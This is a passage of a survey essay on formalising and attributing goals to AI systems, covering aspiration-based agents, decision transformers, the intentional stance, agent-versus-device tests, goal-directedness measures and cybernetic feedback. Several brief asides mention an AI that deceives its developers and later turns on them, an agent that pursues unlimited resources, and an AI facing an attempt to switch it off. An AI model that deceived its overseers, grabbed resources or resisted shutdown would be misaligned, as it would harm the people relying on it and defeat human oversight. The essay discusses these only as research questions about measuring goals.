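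### An acceptable range

An agent that tries to maximize its score or chance of success can still use all of these formats. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the agent "aspirations", which are constraints on the average results it should achieve, possibly on several criteria at once.

When there is only one criterion, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest average results it could reach from its current situation. If the average it aspires to lies between them, the agent can meet it. It picks one action that would give at most that average and another that would give at least that average, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall average match the aspiration. It then sets a new aspiration for the situation that results.

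Suppose that the town wants a tower with an average height of 50 metres, and that the choice is between a modest design of 40 metres and a bold one of 80. If p is the probability of choosing the bold design, then

40(1 − p) + 80p = 50,

so p = 1/4. The builder meets the aspiration exactly, but the town gets a tower of either 40 or 80 metres. In the same way, an agent asked to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. A sensible aspiration must therefore also limit how far results may spread, or how extreme the agent's actions may be.

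Many policies can meet a constraint, while few achieve a maximum, so there is usually room for such limits. Dima and colleagues want to use this freedom to apply safety criteria. The format works well when a certain amount is enough, as when the town wants a tower that people can see from the river and doesn't care about further height. It can't express that higher is always better, and someone has to choose the numbers.

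### Acting from a target

An agent can also act from a target without comparing its options. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on records of past behaviour that give the total reward still to come, the situation and the action at each step. The user enters the total reward they want, and the network predicts the action that would go with it. The user then subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. After training only on random walks through a graph, the network could find shortest paths. It was competitive with a leading method of the time on three of four Atari games.

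A commenter on *On Goal-Models* points out that this agent has no utility function, and that you can't necessarily use it to estimate its chance of reaching the target. If the town enters "room for 1,000 people", the network does what past builders did on projects that ended with room for 1,000. Those actions may not be the ones most likely to produce that result, or the ones the town would choose if it knew the risks.

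Past builders may simply have been lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and the other two are bets that lose on average. One of the bets pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. If the training records contain all three actions equally often, a third of the runs that end with exactly 1 come from this bet. An agent with a target of 1 therefore takes the bet a third of the time, and its average return is

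1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17.

The agent could have got a return of 1 every time, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. To fix this, Paster and colleagues group runs by what the agent did and use each group's average return as the target. This raised the best score on Connect Four against a randomised opponent from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate, but the improvement can be tiny. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and each appears equally often in the records. The imitator picks the better action 50.5% of the time, so its success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%. The theorem is consistent with the gambling failure, because imitation in that task does raise the chance of getting exactly 1, from 1/2 to 5/6,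 but the target doesn't account for how much the agent loses when it misses.

The agent can also be too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever comes next, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after starting with diamonds and half the time after starting with hearts, so only a third of the winners started with diamonds. A network trained on these players and asked to win will also start with diamonds a third of the time, because its first move depends on how the random players would have continued. It does this even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win.

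Retraining the network on its own games corrects this. By the same calculation, it starts with diamonds 1/2 of the time after one round of retraining, 2/3 after two and 4/5 after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit. They show that it also fixes a problem with hidden information. A network that imitates an expert stock trader without the expert's information buys and sells at random, but predicts a profit every time because the expert always made one.

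According to *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), long runs cause further trouble because the network has to rely on a history that its own earlier outputs helped produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that choosing actions based on a target return finds the best policy only under stricter assumptions than standard methods need, including an environment with almost no randomness.

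### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo starts from predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly predicting actions. His example is an architect whose goal-model is a picture of the ideal cathedral, including how its parts fit together. The architect keeps changing the real building to bring it closer to that picture.

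Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A typical utility function can evaluate almost any possible world, but only by a few simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model like the architect's picture contains far more detail about one building, but it might not help at all to decide between a half-finished cathedral and a new hospital.

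This fits what Demski calls control, as opposed to selection. Selection means comparing candidates and keeping the best, while control means following a single course and correcting it along the way. A rocket locked on a target keeps checking whether it is on course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks that goal-models work best when the agent is already close to its goal, as the architect is once the walls are going up. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer towards that goal, and first has to choose between plans.

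Ngo suspects that these choices also come from control, because people choose plans that fit their picture of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and keep adjusting their lives to maintain that picture. A commenter replied that the student's choice already counts as control in Demski's sense, since the student can pursue only one career and has to predict how it will go. A dancer who learns six dances and performs them all so her coach can pick the best is doing something closer to selection.

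The proposal doesn't explain how the steering works. The architect has to judge which next step brings the building closer to the ideal, but Ngo concedes that it may be very hard to meaningfully score how far a given cathedral is from it. Choosing the step that seems to bring the building closest can also be a mistake. If the foundations are cracked, the masons may have to pull down a finished wall, which temporarily makes the building look less like the ideal. Ngo also expects a goal-model to consist of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and he doesn't yet know how they would produce a decision.

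### Choosing between two gambles

Suppose the town can afford only one of two designs. The safe design is certain to hold 700 people. The daring design holds 1,000 with probability 0.6 and otherwise collapses. Let the utility of a collapse be 0 and that of the larger cathedral be 1. The town then needs only one more number, the utility of the smaller cathedral. It should build the safe design if that utility is above 0.6 and the daring one if it is below. The same number determines the choice at any other odds. For example, if it is 0.7, the daring design is worth building only when its chance of success is above 70%.

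No other format handles trade-offs between risky options as well as a utility function. The table shows the town's goal written in each of the other formats and the design each version would lead to.

| Format | The town's goal | Design chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own concepts | "Build a cathedral properly" | Depends on whether "properly" allows a 40% risk of collapse |
| Planning condition | "A cathedral stands" | Safe |
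| Planning condition | "A cathedral for 1,000 people stands" | Daring, even if its chance of success were 1% |
| Scoring program | One point for each person it can hold | Safe, by an average of 700 points to 600 |
| Acceptable range | Room for 550 to 750 people on average | Either |
| Decision transformer | A target of 1,000, with past builders having used both designs | Daring, however often it collapsed |
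| Goal-model | A detailed picture of the large cathedral | No rule for choosing |

The planning conditions give definite answers only if the builder adds a rule to maximise the chance that the condition is true, and the program does so only with a rule to maximise the average score. With these rules, both are utility functions. The average score may also misrepresent what people want, because participants in Davidson and colleagues' study decided how many points each achievement was worth, but nobody asked them whether they would prefer five points for certain to a coin toss for ten or nothing.

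Ngo says that asking an architect to weigh an X% chance of one cathedral against a Y% chance of another "feels like the wrong question", partly because great architects won't compromise on their vision. That may be true of architects, but the town still has to choose which design to pay for. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* suggests that one can sometimes derive a ranking of outcomes from a goal-model, at least within a limited area, much as running code can produce a table of its outputs. Outside that area, the agent would have incomplete preferences. If Thornley is right, this wouldn't necessarily make the agent exploitable, but the town couldn't predict from the agent's goal which design it would build.

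### When the system's concepts change

Suppose next that the town wanted the cathedral to house a saint's bones, and halfway through construction someone discovers that the bones came from a goat. If the utility function gives 1 to cathedrals that contain the saint's bones and 0 to everything else, every plan now scores 0 and the builder has no reason to prefer any of them. A planner whose condition requires the saint's bones will find no plan. With a scoring program or an aspiration, the outcome depends on how the builder measures success. If the measurement only checks for bones in the shrine, the work will continue. A decision transformer doesn't update its beliefs after training, so its target keeps the meaning it had in the old records.

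If a cathedral builder's goal is stated in the builder's own concepts, it can change along with those concepts. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo asks the reader to imagine leaving a simulation for a real world much like it. Most people would still want good food and fulfilling relationships. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* argues that goal-models have a similar advantage, because they can include why one part of a goal matters to the rest. If bones were part of the plan because they would bring pilgrims to worship, the builder can finish the cathedral without them.

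No experiment has yet shown an artificial system repairing a goal-model in this way, and the same flexibility could change a goal for the worse. Ngo gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for gathering resources in a small training environment and comes to pursue as many resources as possible in the real world. When a planner can't find a plan, the town at least knows that it has to rewrite the goal, but a builder who reinterprets the goal may keep working towards something the town never asked for.

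## Attributing a goal because it predicts behaviour

The town's builder had a goal because somebody wrote one down for him, but nobody has done that for a bee, a chess program or a trained neural network, so an observer has to decide from outside whether it has one. Dennett's rule is that a system has goals if treating it as though it had them is the best way to predict what it will do. This definition is behavioural, meaning it goes by what a system does or would do. Researchers have since turned it into formulas that produce a probability or a score.

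### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its move by tracing the electricity through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. Someone who takes the design stance relies on knowing how the program is meant to work and assumes that it isn't broken. We take this stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without looking inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predicts the move a rational player would make in its position.

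Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, which leaves a human opponent with the intentional stance. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that, by Dennett's test, a computer is an intentional system if and only if we can predict it by treating it as though it had intentions, regardless of whether it "really" has them.

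In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate every physical event on Earth but has no notion of beliefs or desires. A human correctly predicts some of the same events by considering what people want. This would look like a miracle to the Martian, because events could have gone another way at so many points. Dennett attributes the human's success to patterns in human affairs that survive physical disturbances. If a road is closed, for example, someone driving home will take another one. Philosophers still dispute whether such patterns make the driver's goal a fact about her or only a fact about how observers describe her.

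Ngo objects that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We can predict a chess computer because we know that people build chess computers to win. We know much less about which goals a neural network with a trillion parameters might have, and we need a theory to work out whether our understanding of human goals applies to it. Ngo also points out that a system can pursue a goal without taking the best actions to achieve it. So if the network does something odd, an observer can't easily tell whether it has an unexpected goal or is pursuing the expected one badly.

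Dennett could rely on common sense to decide which goals to consider, how plausible each one is before the system has done anything, and how many mistakes to allow, but anyone who wants a formula has to specify these explicitly.

### The shorter description

One of the simplest proposals is in Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez accepts Shah's proof that even a twitching robot maximises some utility function, but thinks we should ask whether it is a good idea to model the robot that way.

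A system is goal-directed, on this proposal, if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out what each possible movement would lead to, and pick the movement that scores highest on a utility function that, like Shah's, rewards whatever the robot does anyway. The second program is far longer and predicts nothing that the first doesn't. If the twitching follows a complicated pattern, the first program has to be longer too, but Fernandez expects it to still be shorter than the second.

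Put roughly, a system has a goal when

length(world model) + length(planner) + length(goal) < length(mechanical description).

The world model and the planner take a lot of space to describe, but one copy of each is enough for any amount of behaviour. A robot that only twitches doesn't behave in varied enough ways to make including them worthwhile. A strong chess program does, because "it wants checkmate" is short, while a full description of how it picks its moves may be long. If the system makes mistakes, the goal-based description must also list them. A very bad chess player would need such a long list that the goal might no longer save any space.

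The length of a program depends slightly on the programming language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so two observers who use different languages can disagree about length only by a constant amount. This difference hardly matters for a system as complicated as a person, but it could easily determine which of the two descriptions of a thermostat is shorter, since both are only about a line long.

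Fernandez also describes a looser version, in which the best description is the one that saves the observer the most time. You could predict a chess program by working through its source code on paper, but it is faster to ask what you would play in its position. This version is closer to what people do in practice, but it makes the best description depend on who is predicting. Shah replied that the best model many of his relatives have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. A commenter who defended the definition answered that it should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous. The commenter added that a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser that best models it gains optimisation power.

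Another commenter liked the proposal because systems that fit it would probably pursue instrumental goals. But the commenter doubted it would help with the question people most want answered, whether a proposed AI design might deceive us and later turn on us. To find out whether the design is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with that of various maximisers. By then we could probably see directly whether it deceives anyone.

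Shah made a related point in a comment under *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay for people who work on AI safety. People who argue that AI is dangerous predict that an AI will behave in some new way once it is deployed, because it will be goal-directed. If "goal-directed" only means that we can reliably predict the AI's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, it doesn't explain why those predictions succeed. Their success so far is evidence that the behaviour has some cause, but we need to know what that cause is to judge whether the pattern will continue.

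### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares probabilities instead of lengths. Its method takes a trajectory, a record of what a system observed and did at each step, and gives the probability that an agent rather than a device produced it. The paper describes a device by a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to maximise.

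They start by giving the two possibilities equal probability. Let G be the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration and weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. Let D be the same average over devices. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | trajectory) = G / (G + D).

A small invented case shows what drives the answer. A robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it moves right ten times. One explanation is a habit, "go right", which is one of four possible habits. Another is that the robot wants to reach a particular square at the far right, which is one of 16 possible targets. Suppose that in both cases the robot makes the expected move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. Both explanations predict all ten moves equally well, so only their starting plausibility differs:

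habit: 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰
goal: 1/16 × 0.9¹⁰

The habit wins by 4 to 1. Now put a wall in the way, so that the robot has to step up to get round it and later step down again, and assume that there is only one best move at each point. The goal predicts each of these sideways steps with probability 0.9. The habit gives each of them only 0.1/3, or about 0.033, which is 27 times less. The odds in favour of the goal are now

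1/4 × 27 × 27 ≈ 182 to 1.

The two explanations predict the same behaviour until the robot reaches the wall. An observer who never sees the robot meet an obstacle has little reason to prefer the explanation that attributes a goal to it, however long it keeps moving right.

The odds also depend on what the observer put on the two lists. With 1,000 possible targets instead of 16, they would be about 3 to 1 instead of 182 to 1. If habits could depend on whether the way to the right is clear, there would be 16 of them, including "go right, but go up if something blocks the way". That habit predicts the step up but not the step down, so the odds still favor the goal, but only by 27 to 1. If the wall and the target were placed so that both sideways steps went up, the habit would predict every step and the odds would be even.

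Orseau and colleagues used a larger grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could want any one of them. A device could respond to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so a device could follow any of about 280 trillion rules. They averaged over all error rates instead of fixing one. The table gives approximate odds, calculated from the probabilities they report.

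| What the system did | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 260 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The system that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because its balloon was hard to reach and it probably wouldn't have got there without aiming for it. Under this method, a system can therefore be quite incompetent at pursuing its goal and still count as an agent.

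The result for random movement is less reassuring. The formula returns a 92% probability that the system is a device, even though giving all four moves an equal chance at every step would have predicted those 100 moves slightly better than either the devices or the agents did. The formula compares only these two descriptions, so a high probability means only that one did better than the other.

The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" describes the wall-follower completely. Orseau and colleagues think that once people notice this, they are less tempted to say, as they otherwise may be, that it wants to avoid walls. That seems fair, but the experiment could not have supported avoiding walls as a goal, because it wasn't one of the four goals included.

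In another run, the system headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds for the same trajectory favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. This result illustrates Ngo's objection, since the observer had to know beforehand that agents sometimes change goals.

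The lists also affect how a method classifies people who follow rules. Someone who keeps every promise whatever happens fits a short rule about actions, so a method that expects goals to concern outcomes would tend to class her as a device. In an online exchange about coherence, a defender of utility functions more or less accepted this. The defender starts by guessing that any agent follows a simple policy, and considers moral rules to be largely policies, but thinks simple goals and beliefs better predict what people do in unusual situations where they have time to think. The other participant agreed but said that this supports the everyday idea of a goal at least as much as it supports utility functions, and that ordinary talk about goals can handle moral rules without making them complicated.

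For systems outside a toy grid, Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every device that a computer could run and giving each a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. However, some of these devices contain planners and can imitate any agent. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most as many extra bits as the length of the planner, so the agent description can gain only a limited advantage, however long we observe the system.

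They consider penalizing devices for computing time as well, so that a device that imitates a planner gets a large penalty. But their method doesn't penalize agents for planning, so if it penalizes devices for computing time, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). The factor of 2 in the exponent doesn't follow from Dennett's rule.

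The method doesn't use information about how a system works inside. One informal example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through possible continuations, so in one sense it only reacts to the board. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think the network strongly invites the intentional stance. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

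### How much better than guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tests how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does, instead of comparing the goal with a mechanical description. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), comes in degrees, so it doesn't sort systems into agents and devices.

In their first example, MacDermott and colleagues place a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. They ask how well the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts its choice. This hypothesis doesn't include how good the mouse is at getting cheese, so they consider every possible success rate. For each rate, they take the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among those that succeed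 that often. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill.

For a single choice, these policies have a simple form. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the action).

If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, it picks the better action more and more reliably, and if β is negative it tends to pick the worse one. MEG uses whichever β best predicts the real mouse:

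MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of options)].

If there are several decisions, MEG adds up their contributions. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess, so MEG is 0 if the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse does.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction is then 90%, and with logarithms to base 2 the score in bits is

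0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53.

A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always does scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their perfect mouse scores 0.69 and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the highest score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

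MEG doesn't change if someone doubles all the utilities, and it shouldn't, since the units of a utility function are arbitrary. An older method lacks this property, so it would make the same mouse look more goal-directed if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. MEG is also 0 for anything that a system can't influence. A football fan who shouts at the television isn't goal-directed towards the result of the match by this measure, however much she wants her team to win.

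For tasks with many steps, the algorithm starts with a value of β and works backwards from the last step to find the matching policy. It then compares this policy's average utility with what the real system achieves. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if it does worse, until the two agree. When the goal is unknown, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

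MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without going over a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. For an agent that took the best route to a single goal square, MEG with respect to the real reward was 37.8. It fell to 16.8 when the goal region had three squares, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The version that searched for a utility function gave between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the region. This score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

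The other experiment made the agent act at random some of the time. Both scores fell towards 0 as it became more random. But when just one action in ten was random, the score for the real reward had already fallen to 2.4, while the version that searched for a utility function still gave 26.1. This is probably because the policies in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, MEG can badly underrate a system that is pursuing exactly the goal we suspect but whose mistakes don't follow that pattern.

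The choice of what to measure matters even more. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score, including Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If a system has a goal that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low, and they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

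Leaving out the mechanical description also means that a habit can score as highly as the pursuit of a goal. Suppose the robot on the grid can reach a certain square in time only by going right ten times, and it always does so. Each move is a choice among four, worth 2 bits, so the robot's MEG towards that square is 20 bits, the highest possible. That score shows only that the robot isn't moving at random, and in the invented case above, with the same ten moves, the plain habit of going right was the better explanation by 4 to 1.

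MEG can't always separate final goals from instrumental ones either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. An agent trying to influence next week's state will therefore also seem to be aiming at tomorrow's. This lets an observer detect goal-directed behaviour without waiting a week, but she may mistake an instrumental goal for a final one.

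Finally, MEG describes a system only in the situations it encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG also requires the ability to try out other policies in that environment, and may be impractical for large systems.

### The cost of doing as well

Kosoy's definition asks how complicated a system has to be to achieve what this one achieves. Suppose we explain a policy π by a utility function U and some beliefs about the environment, written ζ. The explanation is a good one if the goal and the beliefs are simple, but every policy that does as well by their lights is complicated. Kosoy gives π a "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there are a U and a ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

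C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here C stands for complexity. ζ₀ is a set of default beliefs that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, and more to the simpler ones. D is a standard measure from information theory that grows as ζ departs from ζ₀, so it penalizes explanations that attribute unusual beliefs to the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits, specifying the beliefs takes 200, and specifying the least complex policy that would play as well takes 50,000. Then g is 48,800. The twitching robot's g is far lower, because its policy is so simple that no goal could be simpler. Shah's construction also gives a low g, even for complicated policies, because a utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does has to contain the whole policy. C(U) is then about as large as C(π), and g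 is roughly 0.

In the simplest version, C is the length of the shortest program that does the job. Kosoy first thought this couldn't work, because "do whatever is best for U, given ζ" is itself a short program. Planning adds only a few lines once U and ζ are written down, which seemed to leave no gap for g to measure. Kosoy later withdrew this objection. The formula adds no penalty for the default beliefs ζ₀, but no computer can calculate with them exactly, so a program that plans well using them may have to be long even when the goal is short.

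The same feature makes g impossible to compute. Finding the length of the shortest program for a task requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce an answer. The default beliefs have the same problem. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if its g is infinite, but such a policy would have to be uncomputable, so no machine could follow it.

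Kosoy's other version also counts the time and memory used to run the system and to prepare it, for example by training. Someone could then at least try every program up to a given total resource use, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Kosoy listed the difficulty of evaluating g as an open problem. This version also requires a weight for each resource. Kosoy suggests setting the weight of program length to 1, but the observer has to choose the others.

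The definition allows any utility function and any beliefs, so nobody has to list candidates. But several pairs of utility function and beliefs might explain the same behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that, for a sufficiently intelligent policy, all good explanations would imply roughly the same thing about what it should do. Kosoy then said that the formal version of this conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

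An incompetent agent scores low on this measure. A beginner may want to win at chess as much as a grandmaster does, but a fairly simple program could match the beginner's results, so g is small. This is reasonable for a measure of goal-directed intelligence, but it means a low score could indicate either that an agent has no goal or that it lacks the skill to pursue one. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a later overview of Kosoy's research programme, raises a different worry, that some very agentic programs might score fairly low on a measure in the programme because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. A program that lists possible plans, scores each one and carries out the best clearly pursues a goal, but it may be only a few lines long.

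## Attributing a goal because the system adapts

A planning program of a few lines and a table with thousands of entries can play a game identically. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives the example of noughts and crosses. One player uses the rules to work through every possible continuation from the current position, then chooses the move that does best against the strongest replies, a method called minimax. The other looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. If the table were copied from the first player's moves, nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play.

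If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, and X has two crosses in the top row with the third square empty, X will still fill that square if it follows the table, and lose at once. The minimax player applies the new rules and plays elsewhere. Shah thinks that only the minimax player looks as though it is trying to win. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. Taking the intentional stance also means predicting from a goal, but it can work well on a system that has only ever faced one kind of situation. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on predictions about new situations, such as the first time somebody tries to switch the system off.

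The result depends on which goal the observer has in mind. A player that wanted three in a row for its own sake would also complete the top row under the reversed rules, so it would look just like the table. A different change, for example a larger board, would separate them, because this player would still try to make rows, while the table would have no entries for it.

### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a system's purpose can be seen in how it corrects itself came from work done during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and some other state. *Behavior,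 Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out the idea.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They admit that this definition is vague and clarify it with examples. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A roulette wheel's designer deliberately gave it no purpose. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. This is close to Ngo's distinction between a design objective and a system's own goals, although few people would now say that a torpedo wants anything.

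The torpedo uses negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course it is, and it steers to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, but not necessarily throughout. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so it depends on what it saw beforehand. Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard and swing in ever larger arcs until it misses. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to their mouths, they spill it in much the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback.

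The account also deals with the old puzzle of how a future state can cause a present event, which Barandiaran and Rama raise in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The torpedo's present error moves the rudder, so the future hit, which may never happen, doesn't have to cause the movement.

### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

In the 1950s and 1960s the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour without assuming any particular mechanism. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes depending on conditions. Nagel discussed plasticity alongside persistence, a system's tendency to keep heading for the end by changing what it does when something disturbs it. The human body shows both when it keeps its temperature within a narrow range by sweating in the heat and shivering in the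 cold.

A pendulum is a problem for this definition because it ends up hanging straight down whichever way and however hard someone pushes it. Nagel answered that the disturbance and the correction must be independent, meaning that the laws of physics would allow any combination of the two. Hot weather can go with any amount of sweating, for example, and it takes a working body to match the sweating to the heat. But how far someone pushes a pendulum determines the force that pulls it back, so Nagel's requirement excludes it. Applying the requirement takes some knowledge of how the system works, so the definition no longer rests on behaviour alone.

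The other standard objection concerns goals that are missing or out of reach. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. A cat may wait all evening at a hole that the mouse has already left. No mouse is there to send it signals, but the cat is surely waiting for one. Plasticity can explain the cat's goal, because the cat would have caught a mouse in many circumstances where there was one. But it can't explain the goal of a man who spends his retirement trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, so he wouldn't succeed in any circumstances, and the only place to look for his goal seems to be in his head.

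### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists have an experiment that distinguishes goals from habits using only behavior. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, usually by letting the rat eat some away from the lever and giving it an injection that makes it ill. When the rat later returns to the lever, it should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on as before if pressing has become a habit set off by the sight of the lever.

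The lever must deliver no food during this final test. If it did, even a rat acting purely from habit could taste the food and eventually learn to stop pressing. When no food arrives, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is bad. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that combining goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

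Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic version in the early 1980s. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then used illness to turn some rats against the first food and the others against the second. Rats that had been turned against the food they worked for pressed less than the others. All the rats had been ill, so feeling unwell can't explain the difference. In a later study by Adams, rats that had earned about a hundred rewards showed the same effect, but rats that had earned about five hundred kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

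An animal can therefore begin pressing a lever to reach a goal and end up pressing it out of habit, although the behaviour looks the same to an observer throughout. Whether behaviour is goal-directed depends on the particular behaviour and the stage of learning, so a rat that presses out of habit may still have goals when it is looking for water. A trained program can behave in either way. A program that has stored only how good pressing has been so far needs new experience of pressing before it stops, but one with a model of what pressing leads to can recalculate without that experience.

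A rat that keeps pressing the lever may also have had another goal all along, such as hearing the click. Experimenters can spoil only a reward they have identified. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes this objection to tests of goal-directedness in general, because such tests assume that someone can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test for them.

### Optimising systems

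*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes both whatever is doing the work and whatever it is working on. Builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint are one example. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

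The target set has to be small. Most machines end up broken if left alone for long enough, but they can break in so many ways that the set of broken states is too large to be much of a target.

Flint's clearest case is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

which moves x in the direction that makes (x² − 2)² smaller. From a guess of 1 the first step leads to 1.004, and later steps approach 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the program works its way back down to the same answer. Most software would crash or return a wrong result after that kind of interference.

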